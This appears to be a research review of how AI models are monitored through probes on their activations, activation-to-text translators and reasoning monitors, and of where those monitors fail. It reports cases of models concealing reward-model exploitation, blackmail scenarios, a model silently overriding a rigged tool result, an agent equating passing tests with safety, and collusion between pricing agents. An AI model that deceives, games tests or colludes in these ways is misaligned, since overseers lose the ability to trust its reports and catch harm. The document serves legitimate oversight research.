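- In the obedience test, the model has to put its answer to "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", breaks the rule, while the wrong reply, "[11]", follows it.
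- In the likelihood test, the model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds, mostly of wrong answers, another wrong answer is the more likely continuation.
- In the belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.

The earlier probes did by far the worst on the obedience test. All of them scored below 0.5 except the one based on "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956. That probe also scored 0.000 on Nora's arithmetic and 0.196 on the personas' answers under their own prompts, so its high score does not count as a success. Results on the other two tests were mixed, and several probes passed one or both.

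The fix follows the same logic as the toy example. The researchers trained a linear probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, and added questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. In one example, the system prompt instructs the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers labeled "Yes" as true and "No" as false in the training data. The new probe scored 0.976 when both answers shared the persona prompt, and 1.000 on all three confounder tests.

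This suggests that such failures are not inherent in reading activations. If Llama had stopped representing the facts while playing a persona, no choice of training examples could have let a probe recover them. The closest earlier probe, trained on statements in chat format, reads the same layer and token as the repaired one. A version of the repaired probe trained only on the same two topics, cities and translations, did about as well as the full version. The examples that set truth against obedience therefore account for nearly all of the rise from 0.105 to 1.000 on the obedience test.

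They account for less of the progress on personas. Most of that progress came from reading the token that ends the reply instead of the last token of the statement. This change alone raised the plain-text probe's score under the shared prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. The researchers also acknowledge that they designed the training data with the confounders in mind, which makes the perfect scores on the confounder tests less impressive.

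They warn that other confounders probably remain, and their best evidence is the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 31B. It scored 1.000 with each answer under its own prompt and at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests, but only 0.171 when both answers shared the persona prompt. Something other than the three known confounders must have caused the failure. The repaired probe did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3 27B. Its labels come from facts that people can check, so it is unclear how it would do on questions nobody can answer.

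A broader remedy is to vary the training data so that few other features coincide with the target. Hollinsworth and colleagues followed both honest and deceptive replies with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and included both "yes" and "no" as answers. A conversation could therefore contain a lie and end with an honest answer, or contain an honest reply and end with a lie. They also balanced the two classes exactly and controlled for transcript length and number of messages. Their probe could tell one model's lie from another model's honest use of the same denial, which a probe that tracked only wording could not do.

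### Probes that recognise the situation

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) tested three methods that might warn a developer before a model acts, and all three fell short.

One method used the direction that separates a specially trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original. It told the two models apart perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The researchers then gave Qwen the beginning of an unsafe response. The model continued unsafely in 342 cases, and the score along the direction never crossed the alarm threshold in any of them. A direction can distinguish two models without carrying any information about what either will do next. But the count depends on the threshold, so it doesn't show whether unsafe continuations scored higher than safe ones.

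Another study applied probes to Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of an unsafe beginning. The features the probes read identified the topic almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but the best probe for the model's future behaviour reached only 0.801. Its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Some of this modest success may have come from the topic, if the model behaves unsafely more often on some topics than on others. Probes trained on one topic and tested on another showed no benefit in five of six pairings.

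An experiment on Gemma-3-27B used directions associated with emotions, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. It compared two prompts with the same opening, and the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the first difference in the input. Identical input always produces identical activations, so no monitor can tell from the shared opening how two such prompts will diverge. Adding an emotion direction to the activations affected the model, but tests with directions for unrelated subjects, such as cats and weather, weakened the case that emotion was responsible.

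Detecting misconduct after it happens seems easier. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked an agent a question after each action, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, and applied their probes to the answer. The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.987 on a benchmark where some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden task. By then the agent has already acted, but a developer could still stop it from going further.

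### When the text is wrong in the same way

A confounded probe produces a joint failure only if the reasoning monitor makes the same error. In the Qwen experiment, the probe did not flag the unsafe response, but anyone reading the response could have seen that it was unsafe. A probe that tracks reply length would also make mistakes, but a reader would have no reason to make the same ones, so the two monitors would often disagree.

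Confounders are dangerous when they also shape the model's written reasoning. Suppose a medical chatbot drifts during a long conversation into the role of a healer who believes that a certain herb cures infections. Its written reasoning sincerely recommends the herb, and a reader who knows nothing about the herb finds no fault with it. If the probe tracks what the healer believes, it scores the recommendation as true. Both monitors miss the dangerous answer because the same false belief shapes the written reasoning and the probe's score. A probe would catch the error if it tracked what the model says about the herb in its ordinary assistant role.

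In the closest experiment to this, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to general questions. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving two examples of reversed answers inverted the probe's scores. They therefore added opposite-day conversations to the probe's training data, much as von Klinski and colleagues later did with instructions to answer wrongly.

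They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had answered 77.8% of questions about chakras correctly before the conversation, and it answered none correctly afterwards. The improved probe now scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. On general questions, Gemma was still right 95% of the time and the probe still worked. A developer who checked the probe with ordinary science questions in the middle of that conversation would have found nothing wrong.

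Gemma's answers and activations agreed, but both were wrong. The experiment shows only part of a joint failure, because it had no reasoning monitor and a competent one would probably have flagged the model's claims about chakras.

Von Klinski and colleagues' repaired probe scored 0.900 on the same model when both answers shared a persona prompt, but they tested it only on single questions and left drift over long conversations for future work. Running their probe on the chakras conversation would be an easy way to find out whether better training data are enough.

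### Whose belief a probe reads

If a model can play both a climate scientist and a conspiracy theorist, "what the model believes" could mean what the current persona believes or what the default assistant would say. Lampinen and colleagues found a probe that followed the persona. They had Gemma argue both sides of whether it is conscious, and the probe's scores shifted back and forth as Gemma switched sides. Stories that were plainly fiction changed the scores much less.

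Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about historical characters. They had Llama 3.3 70B play figures such as Darwin and used a probe to score false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an aether. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training the model on in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by the claims 14% of the time. Prompting alone also changed the model's answers far more than the probe's scores.

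*Emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly, had a larger effect. After a model was trained on bad medical advice, statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators scored 0.28 higher on the same scale. The model defended false claims 56% of the time. A truth probe may therefore be less reliable on misaligned models than on models that are only playing a part, although the rise is far from a complete reversal.

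It isn't clear why the two groups disagree. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, so the model may never have made such claims itself. But moving the statements into the model's own turn didn't significantly change the results. The two groups also tested different models, and a long conversation may have a stronger effect than a prompt.

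The test with Nora suggests there may be no general answer. A score of 1 means the probe tracks the truth, and a score of 0 means it tracks what Nora believes. The probe trained on true and false statements in chat format scored 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4. The same training method therefore produced a probe that tracked the persona's belief on Gemma 3 and the truth on Gemma 4. A developer would have to run such a test on every model, and perhaps again after each round of training.

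Older work was more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the model's knowledge of the correct answer, regardless of its output. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

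Which belief a probe should read depends on its purpose. A probe for the default assistant's beliefs would raise a false alarm when a novelist asks for dialogue by a flat-earther, while a probe for the persona's beliefs would miss a chatbot that had sincerely become a flat-earther. Smith and colleagues note that even the right label for a statement made in character is unclear. When Gemini played the Secret Service agent, it added stage directions about its posture and expression, as though it were writing fiction. One could argue that everything it said in character should count as knowingly false, even the statements that were true, or that none of it should, because fiction makes no claims that could be false.

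In an essay on how models select personas, Anthropic gives an example of deception in which no persona lies. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, and Bob's denial would be honest. Written reasoning in Bob's voice would then be sincere, and a probe for the current persona's beliefs would correctly find no lie, so neither would reveal that the model is withholding what it knows.

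To catch this, a probe would have to detect whether the network has the answer. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried to build one. Their first direction contrasted roles that falsely deny knowledge with honest roles, but it flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether true or false. They then compared cases where Llama 3.3 70B had given exactly the same denial, 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly. At the model's middle layer, none of their persona-based directions separated the two groups better than random directions did.

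Al Zami and colleagues got better results without personas. They collected questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, wrote the same denials of knowing the answer after both, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. This result may still be confounded, because the two sets of questions differ in subject and form. A classifier that read only the questions identified the correct set 95% of the time. The researchers reduced this to 86% with a new set of more closely matched questions, and the direction they built from it met all the criteria they had fixed in advance.

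## Internal readouts that repeat the model's own account

A probe can work as trained and still add nothing to what a monitor has already found in the model's written reasoning. Once a model has written a sentence, that sentence is part of its input, and later activations can encode it. Suppose a coding agent writes "this test is outdated" and then deletes the test. A probe on the later tokens detects the idea of an outdated test, but it would probably detect the same idea if someone else had written the sentence, or if the agent had deleted the test for a different reason. A developer who takes the probe's result as confirmation of the agent's explanation is therefore counting the same evidence twice. As with any two monitors that miss the same cases, the second one finding no problem gives almost no extra assurance.

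### Probes on a model's analysis of insecure code

Li and colleagues ran into this problem in a companion to their study of appeals to authority. They gave DeepSeek-14B 200 pieces of code and asked whether each had a security flaw, what kind it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. They then fed each prompt and the model's written analysis back into the model, and averaged the activations over the first 256 tokens of the analysis. They used probes on these averages to look for three steps: identifying a flaw, tracing how data moves through the program, and assessing whether the flaw is exploitable.

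The probes recovered the steps with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but a classifier that only checked which words appeared in the same passages did about as well. The probes' scores alone therefore don't show that the written reasoning reflects the model's computation. The probes also had no greater advantage over that classifier on DeepSeek-14B's own analyses than on analyses written by DeepSeek-70B. If the activations had held further traces of how DeepSeek-14B reached its conclusions, the probes should have done relatively better on its own analyses. The classifier may have matched the probes partly because Li and colleagues assigned the labels using rules based on particular wording.

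To test whether the network uses what the probe had found, the researchers removed the probe's direction for identifying a vulnerability. They replaced each activation's component along that direction with its average, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote a new analysis. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for each of five random directions (p = 0.051). Only 36 of the 59 pairs contained two verdicts that could be compared, so the real number of changes may be higher. Removing the direction also eliminated the identification step from 13 of the 27 analyses that had originally contained it. This is weak evidence that the direction plays a causal part, and the direction may well affect other things too.

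Li and colleagues separately tested whether the analyses were right, using a jury of three OpenAI models that saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Human reviewers had judged 34 analyses by three different models to be incorrect. The jury labelled 4 of them incorrect, 27 partially correct and 3 correct. The test set deliberately contained many cases that monitors get wrong, so the jury would probably do better in ordinary use. People also found the task hard, but a second expert with the same materials agreed moderately with the first reviewer, while the jury agreed only slightly with either of them. When the researchers made the jury quote evidence from the code, it became too strict and labelled almost nothing correct.

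One of the accepted analyses concerned a program in C, where a string ends at its first null character (a byte with the value zero). The program measured a string with strlen, reserved space for two copies of it plus one null, and copied the string in twice. According to the model's analysis, null characters inside the string would make strlen count too few characters, so the copies would overflow the space. But the copying functions stop at the same null character as strlen. If strlen counts 5 characters, each copy is also 5 characters long, so the two copies and the final null fit in the 11 reserved bytes. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but both human reviewers rejected it.

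A probe trained on the study's labels would very likely have detected "identifies a vulnerability" in that analysis, because the labels record whether the text states the step, not whether the step is correct. The text, the probe and the jury would then all have supported a false claim that someone who knows C could quickly refute.

A developer can avoid some of this double counting by reading the activations before the model begins its reasoning, when there is no written rationalisation to re-encode. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes predicted rationalised answers at that stage.

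### How Claude adds and how it explains adding

A model's activations can also match its account of itself because the network represents that account, even if a different mechanism produced the answer. In March 2025, Anthropic reported tracing how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of steps added rough values, such as "40ish" and "60ish", to get about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to establish that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

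Claude's explanation was false, but it may not have been a lie. Training text contains many explanations of how to carry a one, but nothing that shows how a network should add numbers internally. Other models don't seem to use the schoolbook method either. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations of numbers, much like moving around a clock face.

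A model's representation of its method can therefore differ from the method it uses. While Claude writes that it carried the 1, its activations presumably represent carrying. A probe trained to detect carrying would match the text, and both would be wrong about how Claude had produced 95. Anthropic found the discrepancy by tracing the computation that produced the sum, not the one that produced the explanation. The error is harmless in arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer. It would matter more if a model that screens loan applications attributed a refusal to the applicant's income, and represented income as its reason while writing this, when the refusal had another cause.

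### Whether models can report their own states

Some deception probes read a model's activations while it answers a question about its own conduct, such as whether it just lied. These answers are more useful if the model draws on something other than the transcript, because an outside reader could judge the transcript equally well. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 seemed to show that models can monitor their internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined these experiments and found simpler explanations for the results.

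Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama short descriptions of behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her. A probe trained to detect ethical violations scored the model's activations on each sentence, and the researchers turned the scores into two labels. They then showed the model labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones, which it did with accuracy well above chance. Since the labels came from the model's own activations, the researchers concluded that it could monitor those activations. But a model could do equally well by judging whether the conduct was wrong.

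Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels at random before training the probe. The resulting probe still picks out a direction in the activations, so a model that could inspect its activations might still predict the probe's labels, even though they no longer depend on what the sentences mean. The model's accuracy fell close to what it would have got by always guessing the more common label. In a second version, the labels came from the main axis along which the activations varied, and a linear classifier given only the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, did about as well as the model.

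The relabelling control shows that the original success did not require introspection. It is weaker evidence that models cannot introspect, because the model has to infer from a limited number of examples which arbitrary direction the labels follow, and it might fail at that even with some access to its own states.

In the other well-known experiment, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added a vector representing a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". Claude sometimes did, and it rarely reported one when nothing had been injected. Singh and colleagues added a condition that changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B reproduced the original result, but they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. Given a choice between tampered activations, manipulated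 text and neither, they couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference. They may have detected only that something was odd. The researchers had no access to the Claude models Lindsey tested, which might do better.

Singh and colleagues also argue that a model isn't introspecting just because it uses its own activations, since it also uses them to judge whether a film review is positive. They want evidence of a separate process that examines another of the model's computations. A developer monitoring a model may only need its reports of having lied to contain reliable information that the transcript lacks, but these experiments don't establish that either.

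### Turning activations into sentences

A newer kind of tool does not ask the monitored model for a report, and instead uses a second model to translate its activations into English. The natural language autoencoder, which Denamganaï used in the experiment with hints, comes from Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

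1. A *verbalizer*, which starts as a copy of the monitored model, receives a single activation in place of a word's vector and writes four or five short passages describing it.
2. A *reconstructor*, another copy cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

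Before this, both copies learn from summaries that Claude has written of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then keeps the descriptions near that style, since otherwise the two copies could settle on a private code. The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

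If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the reconstruction removes 70% of the error. Anthropic's tools for three Claude models removed 60% to 80%.

This procedure compares vectors with vectors and never checks the description against the facts, so it does not directly reward a true description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) adds that reconstructing activations better does not necessarily reconstruct the model's behaviour better.

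In an example from Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, the source text stated that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then as Scott Gellell and then as Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the reconstructor can still learn from them that the text is revealing somebody's real name. Across the four open models for which Anthropic released such tools, a judge model found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the descriptions' claims. The descriptions were still very informative, since a model that had only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

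Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training, but Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models and saw false claims increase as the reconstructions improved. Lek and colleagues also found that the reward can give the verbalizer no credit for a true and informative description. For example, if an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the description "left or right" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so every guess of length 1 still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as without the description. A different reward, which also credits a description for narrowing the range of possible activations, kept most of the usefulness and limited the growth in false claims.

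Anyone can check these errors against the input text, but a claim about what the model believes is much harder to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for themes rather than trust single details, and to give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. This is sensible for generating hypotheses, but a theme can also recur because it keeps appearing in the model's own text.

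### Knowledge that comes from the tool

A description may also include the translating model's own knowledge or inferences. For example, if a monitored model's activations represent a fictional company and an opportunity for blackmail, the translating model might combine these and write that the monitored model thinks it is being tested, even though the monitored model never drew that conclusion.

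In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether two earlier tools for describing activations in words reveal anything beyond the model's input. On factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, the better tool answered 64% correctly from Llama's activations. The same model also scored 64% when given the original text instead. The questions therefore did not test whether the tool could read anything beyond the input.

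A further experiment used invented people with made-up countries, foods and games. When the monitored model had learned about these people and the tool hadn't, the tool answered none of the questions correctly. When only the tool had learned about them, it named the right favourite food 45% of the time. The tool must have recovered the person's name from the activations and supplied the food from its own training. The models were small and the tools older than natural language autoencoders, but the newer design has a related weakness. Denamganaï points out that its verbalizer starts from the same base model as the monitored model and so shares its priors. If both copies learned the same falsehood in training, a description that repeats it isn't independent confirmation.

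Mathematics problems make it easier to tell whether a description reads the monitored model's answer from its activations or comes from solving the problem separately, because the model is often wrong. In 2026, researchers gave three open models about 900 competition problems and had them answer immediately, without written working. They then examined natural-language descriptions of the last activation before each answer. Gemma 3 27B answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly and 78 incorrectly. The description singled out the answer the model was about to give in 42% of the correct cases and none of the incorrect ones. Only 16% of the descriptions before correct answers even loosely resembled a chain of reasoning, and those before incorrect answers rarely hinted at the mistake.

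The researchers also tried an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations, on Qwen3-8B. Given the activations from the problem text, the oracle reliably produced a neat solution with the right answer. It did so about as often when Qwen3 itself got the problem badly wrong. The oracle probably recovered the problem from the activations and solved it. A developer who relied on the oracle would therefore have seen sound reasoning even when Qwen3's own reasoning was flawed.

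The autoencoders may have failed partly because they were imprecise. Across versions of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup, the average activation was closer to the actual activations than the autoencoder's reconstructions were, for all three models. Errors that large could easily hide the details of a calculation. The models may also not have reached an answer by the layer the autoencoder reads. More accurate tools, or ones that read several layers, could therefore do better.

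Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, measured how much internal readouts add to what the transcript shows. In one case, Gemma described the range of a short function incorrectly in 26 of 30 attempts when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". They collected many such cases and had Claude Opus 4.8 predict, from the original transcript, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into learned features. None of them did better than the predictor that had only the transcript.

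The tools influenced individual predictions, sometimes for the better, but misleading outputs cancelled out the gains. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour it caused, but not the connection between them, which a developer needs to understand why a model acted as it did. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

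### Findings that the transcript did not contain

The same tools have sometimes revealed things that no transcript showed. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this with an attribution graph, which traces how much each internal feature contributed to an output.

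Early versions of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples strongly corroborate the descriptions, because they exist whether or not the tool describes activations accurately.

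The tool also helped in an audit of a model organism that exploited known biases in its reward model and concealed this. AI agents using the autoencoder could identify the root cause without searching the training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model organism, so it may have drawn on what it had learned in that training. This is less of a problem in an audit, because the original model learned the same things, but it would be a problem for a developer who wanted to know whether the model was thinking about its reward model in one particular response.

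The evidence is less clear when the claim concerns a belief. In 7 of 16 evaluations, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, yet the descriptions mentioned one in more than 5% of transcripts. These mentions generally became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they object that a state representing only that a prompt looks artificial would change in the same way, so the results don't show that the model believes it is being tested.

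The best evidence that readouts can do more than repeat the text comes from experiments that hold the text fixed. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Three versions of one base model, each with a different word, receive the same message. Any systematic difference between the descriptions of their activations while they process that message must come from their weights. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which the tool describes the difference between a trained model's activations and those of the original. The tool recovered the secret word for most of the models and could identify the purpose of the extra training before the model had written any tokens. Karvonen and colleagues caution that success on models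 with narrow, deliberately implanted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

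## Outcomes that neither the model nor its overseers can see

An AI system's actions have some effects in the world that its network does not represent, so even a perfect readout of its activations would miss them. If the model has a false belief about those effects, its written reasoning and its activations can both reflect that belief accurately, and a developer who relies on them will make the same mistake.

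### A repair that passes every test

Suppose a billing program sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to repair it. The agent changes the code and runs all 40 tests, which pass. It writes that the repair is safe because all the tests pass, and its activations also represent the repair as safe. But no test covers payments made at midnight on the last day of the month, and the program still charges customers twice for those payments.

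A reasoning monitor finds an honest attempt at a repair, and a lie detector finds that the agent believes what it wrote. Both results are accurate about the agent's belief, but the belief is false, so both mislead a developer who uses them to judge the repair.

Whether a better monitor could help depends on where the fault is. If it is in the code, a careful reader could find it from the transcript alone, as the human reviewers found the mistaken analysis of null characters. But suppose the double charge happens because the bank's computer resends slow requests, and nothing in the agent's input mentions this. The transcript and activations would be identical whether or not the computer resent requests, so a monitor that sees only those could not detect the fault.

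One can call this an ordinary error. The agent was trying to do what the developer wanted but didn't know a fact it needed, as often happens to good engineers. If every such bug counted as misalignment, the word would mean little more than "mistake".

One can also call it misalignment, since the agent's conduct isn't what the developer intended, whatever the agent believes. This view is more convincing if training produced the false belief. An agent rewarded whenever the tests passed may have learned to equate "safe" with "passes the tests", and to stop looking for faults once they pass. Its errors would then cluster where tests are missing, and making it better at passing tests wouldn't remove them.

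The two explanations predict different behaviour. If the agent merely lacked a fact, it should fix the midnight payments once someone mentions them, and should look for untested cases when it has time. If training taught it to aim at passing tests, it will tend to do neither unless someone adds a test. The agent needs better information in the first case and different training in the second.

Researchers who study collusion between AI agents disagree in a similar way about intent. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) discuss an earlier definition that left out intent because the harm occurs with or without it. They prefer to judge agents by whether an outside party, such as the platform's operator, considers their actions harmful. By that standard, the double charge matters whether or not the agent was sincere.

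### The guarded vault

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, posed a related problem in which the model does have the missing fact. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. It works in three steps:

1. A *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
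2. A second model, trained on human judgements, rates how good the predicted footage looks.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one that rates highly.

The search may choose a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, because the resulting footage looks just as good. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor would in some sense know about the tampering, since it had to take the tampering into account to predict the footage. They want to train a *reporter*, a kind of activation monitor added to the network, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

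Training might produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* says what the predictor knows, put into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions, and says that. Here is how they would answer in four cases:

| What happens | Footage shows | Label a person would give | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
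| Nobody touches the diamond | diamond | present | present | present |
| A thief takes it in plain view | empty stand | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief takes it after visibly taping a photograph of it over the lens | photograph | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief takes it after altering the camera's software undetectably | diamond | present | gone | present |

If developers train only on the first three cases, where people can be confident of the answer, neither reporter makes errors, so the training data don't favor either one. Adding the last case makes the problem worse, because people would label it wrongly and only the human simulator would match their label.

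Developers faced the same problem with probes that could be tracking either truth or obedience, but they could solve it with extra examples because they knew which answers were false. In the vault, the examples that would distinguish the two reporters are the ones people would label incorrectly. If developers end up with the human simulator, their activation monitor makes the same mistakes as a person watching the footage, so its agreement with that person doesn't show that the person is right.

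### Attempts to find better labels

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get labels that reflect more than an onlooker could tell. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits one. An onlooker who thinks of only three others will miss the attack, but the operator will label it correctly. Such labels penalise a reporter that imitates the onlooker, but not one that imitates a person who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would still fail if the AI exploited something no person understood, such as an obscure physical effect in the camera's transistors.

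AI assistants might teach people enough science to label those attacks too. But training a network to predict may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that also explains it to people, in which case the predictor would stay ahead of human understanding. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage, but that model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, and people could not then use it to tell whether the diamond was there.

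These arguments show that training could produce the wrong reporter, not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that work however capable AI becomes. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is "eliciting latent knowledge"), the Alignment Research Center likewise described the problem as unsolved in the worst case and said that such situations might or might not arise in practice.

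### When the model does not know either

A wrong answer counts as a failure in this problem only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. The billing repair doesn't meet the last condition, because the coding agent believes the repair is safe. A direct translator attached to the agent would therefore report that it is safe. A human simulator would give the same answer if the developer also trusts the tests. Even a complete solution to the vault problem would therefore leave the double charge undiscovered. Christiano and colleagues recognise this limit, and note that a human operator may devise a trick that also fools the predictor, in which case the direct translator answers wrongly too.

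It may be hard to tell whether a model has the knowledge. Training rewards the vault's predictor for predicting footage, not for working out what caused it. If a fake diamond looks exactly like the real one, the predictor might predict the footage correctly without determining which one is on the stand. If the reporter then said "the diamond is present", a developer couldn't tell whether it was withholding the predictor's knowledge or the predictor had none.

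### Tests of tampering detection

*Eliciting latent knowledge* was a theoretical report. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) tested the problem on language models, using four text datasets. Each example includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, much as a vault might have several cameras. When every measurement is positive, a detector must determine whether the outcome really occurred or tampering made it appear so. The detector is trained on a trusted set of examples, which overseers understand well enough to rule out tampering, and a wider set in which tampering sometimes happens but is not labeled. The paper reported significant room for improvement in both the detection methods and the datasets.

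The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using the trusted cases to identify the normal reason why the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, rather than to train a reporter to answer questions. The normal reason is that the diamond stays in the vault. An alarm would go off when the model makes the same prediction for a different reason. This approach doesn't need labelled examples of undetectable tampering, but it does need a way to decide when two reasons are different, and an unusual but harmless reason could set off the alarm.

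Mallen and colleagues got more encouraging results. Their probes usually tracked the right answer even when a model's output was wrong. But the researchers knew all the answers and had built the errors into the model, so they didn't test the case where the vault problem is hardest, when a model knows something its overseers don't.

Tampering detectors would also not help with the billing program. All 40 tests passed and nobody had tampered with them, so a perfect detector would correctly find none. The tests measured something narrower than what the developer cared about.

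### Prices that no agent was told to raise

An outcome can also escape notice because it depends on several models at once. The best-studied example is pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two language-model agents set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The agents could communicate only through prices. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit, but didn't suggest colluding or tell them that the competitor was also an AI.

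Demand followed a standard formula, which the agents did not see. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units, each of which costs 1 to supply. The final 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither. When both charge 1.47, each earns about 22.3 per round, and neither can earn more in that round by changing only its own price. This is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92 for each product, and each would earn about 33.8. But a seller that cut its price to 1.65 while the other stayed at 1.92 would earn about 41.0 and leave its rival with 19.7. High prices therefore last only if something keeps each seller from undercutting the other.

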